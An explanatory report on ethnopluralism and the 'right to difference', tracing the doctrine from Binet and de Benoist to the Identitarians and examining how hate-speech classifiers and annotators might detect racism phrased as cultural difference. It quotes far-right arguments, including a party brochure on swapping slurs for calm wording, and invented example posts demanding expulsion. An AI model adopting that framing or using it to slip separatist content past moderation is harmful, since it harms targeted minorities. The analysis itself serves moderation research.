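# Can hate-speech classifiers detect racism expressed as "cultural difference"?

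## What is the "right to difference", and what does a moderation classifier do?

The "right to difference" (*droit à la différence*) is the claim that every people has the right to preserve its own culture. Regional minorities and anti-racist campaigners have used the phrase to ask for protection from forced assimilation. Since the 1970s, parts of the European far right have used it to argue that peoples should live apart, each on its own territory, because mixing would destroy what makes each distinct. This doctrine is called ethnopluralism. Supporters present it as a defence of the world's diversity against multiculturalism and globalisation, while critics have called it a plan for global apartheid.

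Social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules on hate speech, but this argument can be hard for such software to detect. One user might post a slur for Africans and demand that they be sent home. Another might praise African civilisation, regret its erosion by Western consumer culture, and conclude that Africans in Europe should return to the continent where that civilisation can flourish. Both users are calling for Africans to leave Europe, but a filter that looks for abusive words would stop only the first post.

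This report names the wording and the demand separately. *Right-to-difference framing* is wording that defends separating peoples as a way to preserve every culture. Applying the term to a text does not by itself judge the text racist. The *separatist conclusion* is the claim that groups defined by descent should live apart, or that some should be excluded or removed. The leaflet with the slur contains the separatist conclusion without the framing, and the leaflet in praise of African civilisation contains both. A petition for Breton-language schools also appeals to a right to difference, but it contains neither.

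### From race to identity

The demand for worldwide separation is older than the vocabulary now used for it. René Binet (1913–1957) was a French activist who moved from the Communist youth to Trotskyism and then to the Waffen-SS. In a 1950 book, he called for "absolute segregation", both between the regions of the world and inside each nation. The historian Nicolas Lebourg shows in *René Binet, the French Father of White Nationalism* (2020) that Binet made no effort to soften this demand. His newspaper described a "colonization of Europe" by Africans and Asians, in racial terms that any word list would catch today.

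Parts of the later argument were nevertheless already in place. In 1948 Binet's paper accused Zionists and anti-racists of genocide, claiming that they were imposing a racial mixing that would destroy "our race and civilization". In 1951 he convened a meeting in Zurich that gave rise to the New European Order, a neo-Nazi international. Its members wanted Europe to give up its colonies and send "non-native groups" back to the decolonised countries. They could also profess respect for the particularities and traditions of each race while keeping a hierarchy among races. Lebourg thinks Binet's open Nazism limited his direct influence, but finds the French New Right of the 1960s heavily indebted to him.

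In Germany, the word "culture" was already being used in place of "race". The philosopher Theodor W. Adorno examined interviews from 1950 and 1951 with members of a far-right youth league, and noticed that one speaker said "Western culture" where people would once have said "white race". Adorno concluded, in a passage Daniel-Pascal Zorn quotes in *Ethnopluralismus als strategische Option*, that a refined word had replaced a disreputable one, but the claim to dominate remained behind it.

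The French change of vocabulary came through the magazine *Europe-Action*. Dominique Venner, a veteran of the armed campaign to keep Algeria French, helped to launch it in 1963, with the young journalist Alain de Benoist on the team, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Man Who Gave White Nationalism A New Life*. Algeria had become independent the year before, so that campaign had failed. The magazine drew on the "Message of Uppsala", a text that French activists close to the New European Order probably wrote in 1958, and in which talk of inequality blends into talk of difference. *Europe-Action* also moved its readers' loyalty from France to Europe. *Le mouvement identitaire ou la construction d'un mythe des origines européennes* traces the replacement of "nation" by "identity" in these circles to this shift, and adds that the activists themselves regard the spread of the word "identitarian"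 as a victory in a war of words.

De Benoist, born in 1943, became the best-known figure of the movement, and his early writing was openly about race. In a 1966 pamphlet on nationalism, he claimed that only the white race had kept progressing since it appeared. The same year, he co-wrote a book under a pseudonym praising white-ruled Rhodesia. Jean-Yves Camus, in his fairly sympathetic portrait *Alain de Benoist and the New Right* (2019), has no doubt that de Benoist shared the white-supremacist outlook of *Europe-Action* at the time.

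In January 1968 de Benoist and about forty others founded GRECE, a think tank whose French initials stand for Research and Study Group for European Civilisation. It became the centre of what journalists later called the *Nouvelle Droite*, or New Right. The founders had concluded that street activism and elections were useless for the time being. They adopted the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that whoever wants political power must first win the culture, and called this work "metapolitics". As part of this work, GRECE warned its members in 1969 to avoid "outdated vocabulary", which Tamir Bar-On (2015), in *Alain de Benoist*, reads as a code for language that recalled fascism, colonialism, antisemitism or racism.

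The warning is unusually direct evidence that the new wording was deliberate. It does not show whether beliefs changed along with the words, and in de Benoist's case the change took decades. In 1974 he declared that there was no superior race, since "all races are superior and each of them has its own genius". Camus points out that de Benoist drops the ranking of races here but still treats race as a biological reality. By 1977, in his book *Vu de droite* ("Seen from the Right"), de Benoist was predicting that a desire for identity would replace the modern desire for equality. In 2006 he described identity as partly inherited, partly chosen, and developed in dialogue with others.

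Historians and political scientists disagree about how to interpret this path. Bar-On sees a "neo-fascism with a human face", a doctrine adapted to an anti-fascist age, and holds that de Benoist still wants homogeneous regions in which natives take precedence over non-Europeans. Camus replies that critics who see a neo-fascist plan for homogeneous ethnic units forget that de Benoist, in 2006, described identity as constantly evolving through exchange with others. Camus also notes that de Benoist disavowed as "strongly racist" the ideas about Muslims in a 2000 book on immigration by Guillaume Faye, a former leading member of GRECE. A third account comes from the movement's own milieu. According to *Benoist's Pluriversum* (2012), a far-right essay that reproaches de Benoist for having gone soft, Faye regarded the turn to difference as initially a "ruse". In Faye's view, the aim was to use the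 pluralist principles of liberal society against racial mixing, but de Benoist gradually came to believe in them. Faye was an insider, but an estranged one with a reason to belittle his former colleague. If Faye was right, de Benoist used the same sentences first to disguise his aim and later because he believed them, and nobody could have detected the change from the sentences alone.

The word "ethnopluralism" comes from German, and writers usually credit it to a 1973 essay by the sociologist Henning Eichberg. The German weekly Jungle World summarises his position as the view that peoples are so homogeneous and so unalterably different that they are best separated, and notes that the new term let him avoid the word "race". Eichberg's own writing from about that time is harder to classify. His article *„Entwicklungshilfe" Verhaltensumformung nach europäischem Modell?* ("Development aid: reshaping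 behaviour on the European model?") attacks Western aid policy, not immigration into Europe.

Eichberg argues there that aid workers measure other societies against Europe on a single scale and call whatever is missing "underdevelopment". Drawing on anthropologists and linguists, he says that even the perception of time and space differs between cultures, so exporting an economy means exporting a way of thinking. He warns of *Völkertod*, the "death of a people", by which ethnologists meant the loss of a group's distinctness even where its members survive. His examples are Indigenous groups in Brazil and Paraguay. He proposes replacing aid with an "ethnopluralist" approach, in which Europeans would study other cultures and offer them the results to use for their own ends. He grants that this too would export a European norm. He also writes that behaviour, thought and language change over history,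 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that peoples are unalterable.

A reader could take much of that article for left-wing anti-colonialism, and its ideas did come partly from there. Zorn points out that in the 1940s, pupils of the anthropologist Franz Boas used cultural relativism to challenge Eurocentric accounts of indigenous peoples, and that this relativism later influenced both postcolonial theory on the left and the New Right's case for separation. Some people in scholarship and politics therefore use the same vocabulary innocently, and a filter that reacted to the vocabulary would flag them too.

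In *Alain de Benoist, ethnopluralism and the cultural turn in racism*, Daniel Rueda (2021) uses "cultural turn in racism" to describe the shift among European far-right intellectuals from biological and pseudo-scientific racism to hostility towards outsiders based on culture and ethnicity. He places de Benoist's ethnopluralism within that turn and traces its effects since the 1980s on radical-right parties and small extremist groups. The philosopher Pierre-André Taguieff had earlier called the result "differentialist racism", meaning racism based on fixed cultural difference rather than biological rank. Whether the label fits every use of the doctrine is disputed.

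The shift from race to culture was uneven. Adorno's interviewee had already substituted one for the other by 1951, while Faye still wrote of "biological" as well as cultural identities in 1979. Faye said then that he wanted to combat immigration, not immigrants, so that identities on both sides of the Mediterranean might survive. Two decades later, he was preaching "total ethnic war" between Europeans and Muslims in a book that de Benoist disavowed and that led to Faye's conviction for hate speech.

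The idea entered party politics in the 1980s, when several New Right figures joined the Front National, Jean-Marie Le Pen's party. One of them, Jean-Yves Le Gallou, had given the party its programme of "national preference", which would put natives first for jobs and benefits. De Benoist kept his distance. In 1992 he objected that the party treated difference as an absolute, whereas difference exists only in relation to something else. Ethnopluralists disagree among themselves. Some want a Europe only for people of European descent, while de Benoist has proposed territories so small that Muslims could govern some of them, within Europe, under their own religious law.

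From the early 2000s, a younger generation of activists, first in France and later in Germany and Austria, called themselves Identitarians. François (2022), in *En vert et contre tous*, treats GRECE and its dissidents as the first theorists of their ideology, with Binet's New European Order and *Europe-Action* as forerunners. Camus finds it questionable to call de Benoist the father of that ideology. The best-known term the Identitarians contributed is "remigration", a far-right term for the large-scale return of migrants and, in some versions, of citizens of migrant descent. It resembles a technical term from population studies. Where it covers citizens, it expresses the separatist conclusion outright without using an insult.

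### How a platform moderates a post

Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software screens them first. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Most current classifiers process the whole text and return a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category the platform wants to detect, such as hate speech or spam. A high score means that the text resembles posts that people have labelled as belonging to that category.

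Platforms set score thresholds to decide what happens to a post. As a hypothetical example, a platform might automatically remove every post that scores above 0.95, send posts between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Reviewers compare the post with the platform's written policy and then remove it, restrict it or let it stand. They also look at posts that users report, and authors can often appeal. The details vary by company, and some now give the written policy to a large language model and ask it whether a post breaks the policy.

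Human reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier flags or users report. A trained reviewer may recognise a subtle argument that the classifier misses, but a post that scores 0.10 stays online unless somebody reports it, and the sympathetic readers of an ethnopluralist account have no reason to do so.

Two measures describe how well a classifier performs. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 break its rule against hate speech. The classifier flags 120 posts, of which 80 break the rule and 40 do not.

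- *Recall* is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule: 80 out of 120, or about 67%.

The 40 harmless posts the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 20 violating posts it missed are false negatives. The percentage of correct decisions is of little use here. This classifier gets 99.4% of the posts right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

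Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. If the platform lowers it, the classifier might flag 300 posts and catch 90 of the 100 violations. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 30%, and the other 210 flagged posts are harmless. Moving the threshold also doesn't change how the classifier ranks posts, which matters for polite texts. If the leaflet about African civilisation scores lower than a news report that quotes a slur, any threshold low enough to catch the leaflet will also flag the report. To flag only the leaflet, the platform would need a classifier that ranks the two differently.

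Researchers draw a rough distinction between explicit and implicit hate. Explicit hate uses openly abusive language, such as slurs, threats or comparisons with vermin. Readers have to infer implicit hate, for instance from irony, from a stereotype the writer takes for granted, or from what a proposal would mean for the people it concerns. The distinction is about how a text conveys hostility, not how severe it is, because a careful plan to deport a minority can threaten more people than an insult does. When right-to-difference framing counts as hate, it is implicit. Whether it counts depends on the text and on the definition of racism used.

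A single recall figure can hide a classifier's failure to detect implicit posts. Suppose that 90 of the 100 violating posts in the example were explicit and 10 were implicit, and that the classifier caught 80 of the explicit posts and none of the implicit ones. Its recall would still be 80%. Only a separate count for the implicit posts would show that it had missed all 10.

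## How does the argument reach separation without mentioning race?

The right-to-difference argument has three premises and a conclusion. Ethnopluralist authors seldom set all four out together, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Humanity consists of distinct cultures, and each is worth preserving.
2. Each person belongs to one culture, by descent.
3. Mixing peoples on one territory destroys their cultures and provokes conflict.
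4. Therefore peoples should live apart, each on its own territory.

No line mentions race or ranks one people above another. Line 4 is the separatist conclusion, and a reader who accepts the first three lines will find it hard to reject.

### The premise that replaces race

Premise 1 does not lead to separation by itself. Anthropologists, museum curators and campaigners for minority languages all hold some version of it. Premise 3 is ambiguous. Cultures change when they meet, but through trade, television and translation as well as migration, so closing a border to people stops only part of the change. To support the conclusion, premise 3 has to mean that the presence of people from another culture does the damage. Their presence does lasting damage only if they and their children cannot take up the culture around them.

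Premise 2 closes that gap. For example, a woman whose grandparents came from Algeria may have been born in Lyon, grown up speaking French and never lived anywhere else. If people acquire a culture by growing up in it, French culture is hers and her presence cannot erode it. Under Premise 2, however, people inherit their culture from their ancestors, so she remains Algerian, and so will her grandchildren. People are grouped by ancestry and cannot change groups, just as they were when the groups were called races. Treating a culture as a fixed property that people inherit and cannot leave is called essentialism.

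The French philosopher Étienne Balibar describes the same substitution in an essay in *Race, Nation, Class* (1991), his book with Wallerstein. He argues that biology is only one means of making human behaviour look natural, and that culture "can also function like a nature" when it locks people in advance into a genealogy that nothing can alter. Taguieff is more exact about when this happens. In his essay *Le Racisme* (1998), he writes that racism can rebuild itself on cultural difference provided that it makes the differences absolute, treats the resulting identities as impossible to compare, and assumes that the groups are bound to clash. A person can therefore discuss cultural difference without meeting these conditions.

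Taguieff's *Les présuppositions définitionnelles d'un indéfinissable* (1984) distinguishes two racisms by their governing metaphors. One uses the metaphor of rank (*rang*) and places groups on a scale. The other uses the metaphor of blood (*sang*) and aims to keep one's own group pure. A text can drop every claim about rank and still express the concern with purity in words like "roots" and "heritage".

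Racism of this kind existed long before the New Right. Balibar takes modern antisemitism as its prototype. Antisemites dwelt on bodily features mainly as signs of a spiritual inheritance, and they cared less about Jews' supposed inferiority than about their supposed otherness. Taguieff adds that hostility to Jews took a specifically racial form only from about the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth.

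The sociologist Martin Barker found that British writers appealed to nature at a different point in the argument. His book *The New Racism* (1981), which Vridar's *Understanding Racism 3 The New Racism and Commonsense* (2019) quotes at length, examines Conservative speeches and newspaper columns of the late 1960s and 1970s. Alfred Sherman, who ran a right-wing policy institute, wrote in 1978 that Parliament could no more turn a Chinese person into an Englishman than a man into a woman. Barker argues that these writers based such claims on an instinct they attributed to all human beings, to form closed communities and shut out strangers. Nobody in this debate claimed that Chinese people had a different human nature. The politician Enoch Powell spoke in 1969 of "an instinct to preserve an identity and defend a territory", and called it good.

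Barker named this theory "pseudo-biological culturalism". Its biological part is premise 3, the claim that people will always react badly to outsiders, and it needs no theory of separate races. The theory also lets its supporters present exclusion as a kindness, because it treats sending people away as returning them to their "natural home". John Page, a Conservative MP, told the Commons in 1976 that he failed to see how the natural home of a Goan from Malawi could be Harrow West. Another, Robert Taylor, described an immigrant constituent whose husband had deserted her. Taylor had contacted the Home Secretary, and they agreed that the sensible course was to return the family to its "natural environment" in Sierra Leone.

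Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires the assumption that preserving cultures matters more than letting people live where they choose. The talk of conflict in premise 3 also supplies a reason to accept this. If mixing leads to bloodshed, separation protects everybody, including the people it removes, and the question of their freedom hardly arises.

### Turning anti-racism around

After 1945, anti-racists mainly attacked the beliefs that humanity divides into biological races and that some of these are inferior. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published its first statement on race in 1950 and set out to dispel prejudice by spreading scientific facts. According to Taguieff, its scientists saw the dogma of racial inequality as the centre of the racist myth. Anti-racists responded by asserting the equal dignity of cultures and, later, the right to difference.

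Taguieff calls the next step *retorsion*, which means turning an opponent's argument against them. A differentialist agrees that there are no superior races, that culture rather than blood shapes how people behave, and that destroying a culture is a grave wrong. He then applies the principle to his own country. If an Amazonian people has a right to survive as a people, he says, so do the Danes, and immigration threatens the Danes as loggers and missionaries threaten the Amazonians. An opponent who replies that all cultures are equal only repeats premise 1. Specialists in human biology, Taguieff writes, have nothing specific to say against such an argument, because it contains no biological claims.

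Taguieff developed the idea in articles in the mid-1980s, including one from 1985 on French identity "in the mirror of differentialist racism", and then in *The Force of Prejudice*, published in French in 1988. In the book, he argues that racism moved from an argument about races to an argument about cultures. He also argues that anti-racists have to adapt their strategy to the racism they oppose, since refuting biological claims is ineffective against someone who never made them.

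The clearest evidence that activists chose such wording on purpose is a 1990 Front National training brochure quoted by Taguieff. It warned that extreme language frightens the public, and said that one could assert the same thing just as vigorously in calm words. For example, it suggested replacing a slogan that used a slur for North Africans and told them to get into the sea with the statement that France must "organise the return home" of Third World immigrants. Taguieff hears in the replacement an echo of *vivre au pays*, a slogan about living and working in one's own region. The brochure is evidence about only one party's communications, though, and cannot show that everyone who speaks of "return" is using it in place of a slur.

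Balibar adopts the idea of retorsion, translated into English as "turn-about effect", and finds that it happens twice. In the first turn, differentialists use the anti-racist defence of cultural diversity to justify keeping cultures apart. His main example is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had argued that all civilisations are equally complex and equally necessary to human thought. In "Race and Culture", a 1971 lecture for UNESCO, Lévi-Strauss worried about what would happen if the distances between cultures vanished. Differentialists then enlisted him, "whether he likes it or not", to support the claim that mixing cultures would mean the intellectual death of humanity. Balibar does not go as far as calling Lévi-Strauss's doctrine racist.

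In the second turn, differentialists explain racism itself. If cultural difference is the natural environment of human beings, they argue, removing it will naturally provoke aggression. Racist violence becomes a predictable reaction to mixing, and whoever wants to prevent it should respect "tolerance thresholds" and keep populations apart. On this view, anti-racists cause racism by provoking the majority, and it is separatists who take racism seriously. Balibar calls this a "meta-racism" because its proponents claim to have learned from the quarrel between racists and anti-racists. In 1987 Guillaume Faye, the former GRECE theorist, edited an issue of a popular magazine under the title "Immigrants: tomorrow, hatred", which presents hatred of immigrants as a forecast about other people.

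Lentin (2018), in *Short Notes Pierre-André Taguieff and the Demonization of Antiracism*, criticises Taguieff's history of how the right obtained these arguments. Lentin objects that he places most of the blame for cultural relativism on "Third Worldist" anti-imperialists, and so neglects why European states were so keen, after the Holocaust, to find a language other than race. Lentin also rejects his view that anti-racists should always appeal to a colour-blind common humanity, even when police single out an ethnic group for harassment. These objections concern his politics and his account of where the arguments came from, and don't challenge his account of how retorsion works. If Lentin is correct, the material for retorsion came from more sources than Taguieff allowed.

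### How hierarchy returns

Under premise 1, all cultures have equal worth. Balibar argues that this equality is "more apparent than real", and that people rank cultures again when they apply the doctrine.

Hierarchy between cultures comes back partly through power. In Europe, the culture that differentialists want to protect is already that of the state and its schools, so keeping cultures apart blocks the advancement of minorities and does the majority little harm. Balibar points out that affirming the dignity of all cultures doesn't make up for requiring a Black person in Britain, or a child of North African immigrants in France, to assimilate before the society they already live in will accept them. That society describes the demand as progress and as a grant of rights, but still suspects that the assimilation is superficial.

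Hierarchy also returns through the qualities used to tell cultures apart. A consistent differentialist would want every culture to stay as it is, but Balibar says these writers sort societies into open and closed, enterprising and static, individualistic and gregarious. This ranks cultures that prize individual enterprise above the others without calling the others inferior. The Battleground's *Racism Without Race* finds a more direct link in de Benoist's 1977 book, where he complained that a society intent on making everyone the same would erase difference and, with it, hierarchy.

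Today's European ethnopluralists address states that have the power to expel minorities, while the minorities have no such power over the majority. A defender could answer that the doctrine applies to everyone, since Binet's New European Order also wanted Europe to give up its colonies, but Balibar's claim is about what the doctrine does when power is unequal in this way. He considers practice a fairly sure test of racism, but not words alone, and a moderator reviewing a single leaflet can see only its words.

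### Six texts for comparison

The six invented texts below illustrate the differences. "[Group]" stands for any minority defined by descent, and "[slur]" for an abusive name for that minority.

- Text A, abusive: "Get this [slur] filth out of our country. All of them, including those who were born here."
- Text B, biological: "The [group] belong to another race, and no passport changes what is in their blood. They should all leave our country, including those who were born here."
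- Text C, cultural difference: "The [group] have an old and admirable culture, and so do we. When two peoples share one land, both cultures die and hatred grows. The [group] should all go home, including those who were born here, so that each people can remain itself."
- Text D, a minority's request: "People have spoken our language in these valleys for a thousand years, and it is dying. We have a right to be different. Give us schools that teach our children in it."
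- Text E, housing: "The city gained 20,000 residents last year and built 5,000 homes. Until building catches up, the government should admit fewer immigrants, wherever they come from."
- Text F, a critic: "The candidate's leaflet says the [group] 'should all go home, including those who were born here, so that each people can remain itself'. That is mass deportation with good manners. Vote against it."

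A, B and C make the same demand of the same people. C states premises 1 and 3 but leaves out premise 2, which fills the role race would otherwise play. The reader has to infer it from "go home, including those who were born here", since a person can "go home" to a country they have never lived in only if home is inherited. Without the words "including those who were born here", C would still demand removal, but it might refer only to recent arrivals, and the evidence that it targets people by descent would be much weaker.

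D defends a threatened culture and is the only one of the six texts to claim a "right to be different". It calls for schools, which newcomers' children could also attend, and doesn't call for anyone to leave. E calls for less immigration, but its reason would no longer apply if the city built more homes, and it makes no distinction by origin. F repeats C's most important sentence word for word to condemn it.

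### Traces in the wording

Linguists who study racism have methods for describing such differences. The best known come from the discourse-historical approach, which *The Use And Misuse Of Topoi* (2010) counts among the major branches of critical discourse analysis, the study of how language sustains power and ideology. Ruth Wodak pioneered it. In their book *Discourse and Discrimination* (2001), Martin Reisigl and Wodak ask five questions of a text, each about one kind of discursive strategy:

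- Naming: what does the text call the people it talks about? A uses a slur. C says "peoples" and "we", which divides the population in two before any argument begins.
- Attributing: what qualities does it give them? A gives the group filth, B a kind of blood, and C an admirable culture.
- Arguing: how does it justify its demand? A offers no reason. C offers the survival of both cultures and the prevention of hatred.
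- Perspective: from whose point of view does it speak, and how close does the writer stand to the words? F puts the demand in quotation marks and attributes it to somebody else.
- Intensifying or softening: does it turn the force of a statement up or down? C's "go home" is a soft expression for expulsion.

Speakers can make much of the argument simply through the name they give a group. *Legitimising Racism* examines how the far-right British National Party presented white Britons as an "indigenous" people. Indigeneity has a prestige that race has lost, and it links a claim of ancient distinctiveness to a demand for self-determination. The party could therefore use a single adjective to claim the standing of colonised peoples, which is a form of retorsion. Sherman had done the same in 1978, when he called Britain the birthright of its "indigenous peoples".

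To analyse how a text argues, Reisigl and Wodak look for *topoi*, stock rules that take a reader from a reason to a conclusion, usually without being spelled out. Under the topos of threat, if something brings danger, we should prevent it. Under the topos of culture, certain problems arise because a group's culture is as it is. In one variant of the topos of advantage, a measure is supposed to benefit the people it falls on, as in Taylor's case for sending the family to Sierra Leone. Reisigl and Wodak also list a "threat of racism", the argument that fewer immigrants should come because the natives will turn hostile if too many do. This is the everyday form of Balibar's second turn-about effect. Text C draws on all four. Text E relies on the topos of numbers and the topos of burden, under which a country with too heavy a load should lighten it.

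Almost any political argument uses topoi, so their presence doesn't distinguish racist arguments from others. A doctor who wants a vaccination campaign, for example, relies on the topos of threat. The distinction depends on the content an argument gives its topoi. Wodak and Reisigl (2015), in *Discourse and Racism*, summarise Teun van Dijk's finding that racist talk about minorities clusters around three topics: they are different from us, they break our norms, and they threaten us. Such talk also uses two broader strategies, presenting the others negatively and presenting one's own group positively. Text C only partly fits this pattern, because it includes difference and threat but not broken norms, and it presents both groups positively.

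Van Dijk also studied denials of racism, which his 1992 article "Discourse and the denial of racism" treats as a way of protecting the good name of the speaker and the whole group. The familiar form is the disclaimer, "I have nothing against them, but", followed by something negative. Speakers may also deny that they did the act, that they intended it, or that they had the purpose others see in it. They may excuse it as a response to provocation. The most aggressive form is reversal, in which the speaker calls the accuser the real racist.

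Robin Page, a columnist whom Barker quotes through Vridar, wrote that recognising racial differences makes groups want to be among their own kind and leads to distrust of newcomers. He added that race was a matter "of being different", not of being superior or inferior. He needed this disclaimer because he had used the word "race" openly. C doesn't need one, because its praise for the group already counters the charge of racism. That is a reason to regard right-to-difference framing as denial built into the argument, whereas van Dijk's speakers put the denial before the argument. Disclaimers are poor evidence of racism, because people wrongly accused of it say the same things.

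The table marks what each text contains. "Implied" means that the demand makes no sense without the premise.

| Text | 1: cultures distinct and valuable | 2: membership by descent | 3: mixing destroys and divides | Separatist conclusion | Main choices of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Implied | No | Yes | Slur; contempt; nothing softened |
| B | No | Yes, as biology | No | Yes | Race and blood as attributes |
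| C | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes | Praise for both groups; topoi of culture, threat and advantage; "go home" |
| D | Yes, for one culture | No | No | No | Speaks for its own group; asks for a service |
| E | No | No | No | No | Figures; topoi of numbers and burden |
| F | Partly, in quotation | Implied, in quotation | No | Quoted and rejected | Quotation marks; explicit verdict |

Many real texts contain even fewer cues than C, because they tell a story instead of making an argument. Brown (1999), in *The other day I met a constituent of mine*, studied British parliamentary and public debate on immigration from 1957 to 1988. Brown argues that the language of the new racism was already well established in Parliament by the time of Powell's 1968 speeches, and that Powell benefited from it more than he invented it. Barker had dated the new racism from those speeches. Politicians had long relied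 on anecdotes about what some ordinary person had seen or said. Someone who tells an anecdote claims the authority of experience, so people who were not there seem unqualified to object. The speaker also leaves listeners to draw the conclusion, which, according to Brown, they do using older ideas about race.

Barker's book gives a good example from 1978. The *Daily Mail* ran a story about "Roger Coultas", who returned from Australia to find immigrants in his old street in Harlesden, north-west London. He mourned the New Year singsongs and his lost "birthright". The local newspaper doubted that either the man or the street existed and challenged the *Mail* to identify them. The *Mail* did not respond. The story makes sense without any premise about descent or mixing, but readers who already hold those premises will take it as proof of them.

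### What readers see in ordinary comments

Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) at the University of Malta tried this kind of close reading on a larger scale in *Annotating for Hate Speech*. They used 1,130 comments about migration, some 41,000 words, that readers had left under Maltese news reports in 2015 and early 2016, and a second set of similar size about sexual minorities. They first marked each comment as positive or negative towards the minority, then examined how the negative ones expressed that attitude. Unlike Identitarian tracts, these comments show how newspaper readers, rather than theorists, argue for exclusion.

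Much of the hostility was indirect. One commenter wrote that Malta was importing "a discredited, disheveled and destructive culture", which openly ranks cultures but uses no slur and makes no biological claim. Another denied that Maltese people were racist and said that they were only against "illegals", a disclaimer of the kind van Dijk describes. A third argued that Malta "has not got the room to keep receiving these people". The researchers read "these people" as dividing those who belong from those who do not. That reading is plausible but weakly supported, because the rest of the comment is close to text E and those two words are the only grounds for treating it differently.

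The team then tested whether readers agree more if they answer several narrow questions. Twenty-four people, mostly academics and students, judged 15 comments. Half decided whether each comment was hate speech under the definition in Maltese criminal law. The other half recorded the writer's attitude, its target and the means of expression, such as insult, stereotype, sarcasm or a suggestion about what to do with the group. The researchers derived a yes-or-no verdict from those answers. Agreement was 76.8% in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. With only 15 comments, the size of the gain is uncertain.

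People answering the narrow questions largely agreed on whether a comment was negative and whom it targeted, but they agreed far less on how it expressed the attitude, which is what a list of strategies is meant to capture. They blamed this disagreement on their own inexperience at spotting such techniques. Some also admitted feeling tempted to mark a comment as negative because they disagreed with it.

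Siegfried Jäger, a German discourse analyst, observes in *Discourse and Knowledge* that the arguments about immigration at a given place and time are "astonishingly limited", so an analyst soon stops finding new ones. If he is right, there is some hope of analysing such texts, because a fairly short list of premises and topoi would cover most of what people write. But an analyst who recognises an argument may still not know what its author wants. A reader commenting on a report about a Nigerian rape victim in Malta, who was fighting to bring one of her children there, urged the authorities to simplify the process and let her "unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The Maltese researchers could not tell whether the reader wanted the girl brought to Malta or the mother deported.

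## Is it racism, and what separates it from legitimate talk about culture?

Classifiers learn from texts labelled by people, called annotators, who need a definition of racism they can apply. In text C, the writer admires both cultures and wants every member of one group to "go home", including those born in the country. An annotator who thinks racism means ranking races will label C harmless, while one who follows Taguieff will label it racist, and each will have applied their definition correctly. If engineers train a classifier on labels that treat C as harmless, they can't call it an error when the classifier doesn't flag C.

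Opponents of racism also disagree about what the word covers. Balibar (2005), in *The Construction of Racism*, recalls the 2001 United Nations conference in Durban, where delegations split over whether Zionism and caste discrimination counted as racism.

### Changing a definition made in 1950

Balibar and Taguieff call the right-to-difference argument racist when it uses inherited culture in place of race. Balibar also gives a historical reason, arguing that the modern category of racism dates from the UNESCO statements of 1950 and 1951, which grouped antisemitism, colonial rule and segregation by skin colour, and traced all three to a false theory of biology. Scholars chose that grouping just after the war. On this account, the cases they considered had biology in common, and later scholars may revise the definition when the cases change.

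Balibar admits that removing biology from the definition of racism makes it hard to say where the category ends, since it now "seems to cover every phenomenon of discrimination". He asks whether a candidate may say that there are "too many immigrants", or that they "cannot assimilate", and leaves both questions open. He suggests "internal exclusion", the exclusion of people who are already inside a society, as a possible new criterion, but leaves examining it to later work.

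### Stolcke's case for another name

The anthropologist Verena Stolcke accepts most of the facts in this account but rejects the name. In a 1993 lecture, published as *Talking Culture* with seven comments from other scholars (Stolcke 1995), she argued that the European right had developed a different doctrine, "cultural fundamentalism". She did not mean to excuse the doctrine, and said that "to combat the beast we need to know what sort it is."

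Racists, in her account, divide humanity into groups of unequal worth. They typically use this division to explain why some members of a society are poor or powerless, blaming a defect in the victims alone. Cultural fundamentalists divide people into nationals and foreigners, which is a symmetrical division because every national is a foreigner somewhere else. They claim a natural basis for it in the supposed instinct against strangers that Barker had described, rather than in race. They therefore assign each culture its own territory without having to rank any of them.

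Stolcke traces these ideas to the nation-state rather than to race science. In an 1882 lecture, the French historian Ernest Renan described the nation both as a daily plebiscite, which suggests that anyone who consents can join, and as a heritage received from ancestors, which suggests that consent is not enough. European citizenship law has mixed the two principles ever since. The right could therefore draw on beliefs about belonging that most voters already held.

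One of Stolcke's grounds matters especially for sorting texts. She says cultural fundamentalists' doctrine has "a certain openness" because they blame a universal instinct rather than a defect in the newcomers, so immigrants may stay if they assimilate. There is no such openness in text C or in the views of Alfred Sherman, one of her main British examples, who denied that Parliament could turn a Chinese person into an Englishman. Her description fits a politician who demands that immigrants learn the language and adopt local customs better than it fits Sherman or text C.

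Walter Zenner, one of the commentators, turned this difficulty into a test. He asked how people are supposed to acquire the national consciousness that the right wants to protect. If they acquire it through upbringing, a government could secure it with limited immigration and assimilationist schools. If acquiring it is "practically biological", Zenner wrote, the doctrine is simply racist. He also suspected that many culturalists still held biological explanations but kept them in the background.

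Peter Fitzpatrick attacked the claim of symmetry. Stolcke had quoted Margaret Thatcher's 1978 statement that Britons feared being "swamped by people with a different culture". Fitzpatrick pointed out that just before this, Thatcher had specified people from Pakistan and the "New Commonwealth", meaning the mainly non-white former colonies. He observed that people who talk this way have little trouble with foreigners from certain other cultures. Taguieff had made a similar point in a 1987 passage that Stolcke cites, arguing that nobody rejects foreigners as such and that the choice of which ones to reject reveals a hierarchy.

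Alex Stepick gave an example from Miami, where white leaders in the 1980s first expected Cuban immigrants to assimilate, then came to praise their Spanish as good for business. Black Haitian immigrants never received that welcome, and the federal government worked to keep them out. Stepick also summarised Stolcke as showing that cultural fundamentalism is racism in a new form, the thesis she had set out to refute. If a sympathetic specialist could miss her distinction between cultural fundamentalism and racism, annotators working through hundreds of posts probably will too.

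In her reply, Stolcke conceded that Thatcher's statement was less clearly about culture than she had suggested, and that in practice the doctrine affects the poor of the Third World and not, say, an Arab oil magnate. But she denied that the colour of the people excluded is enough to prove racism. She argued that appearance may now be a sign that somebody is foreign, whereas in classical racism it was the reason for excluding them.

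Stolcke and her critics partly use different evidence. She analyses what the doctrine claims, while Fitzpatrick and Stepick look at whom it is used against. An annotator can check the claims in a single post, but can check the choice of target only if the writer names one. In text E, the writer wants less immigration until more homes are built, and adds "wherever they come from". If the same writer objected only to immigrants from Africa, the housing shortage would no longer explain the demand.

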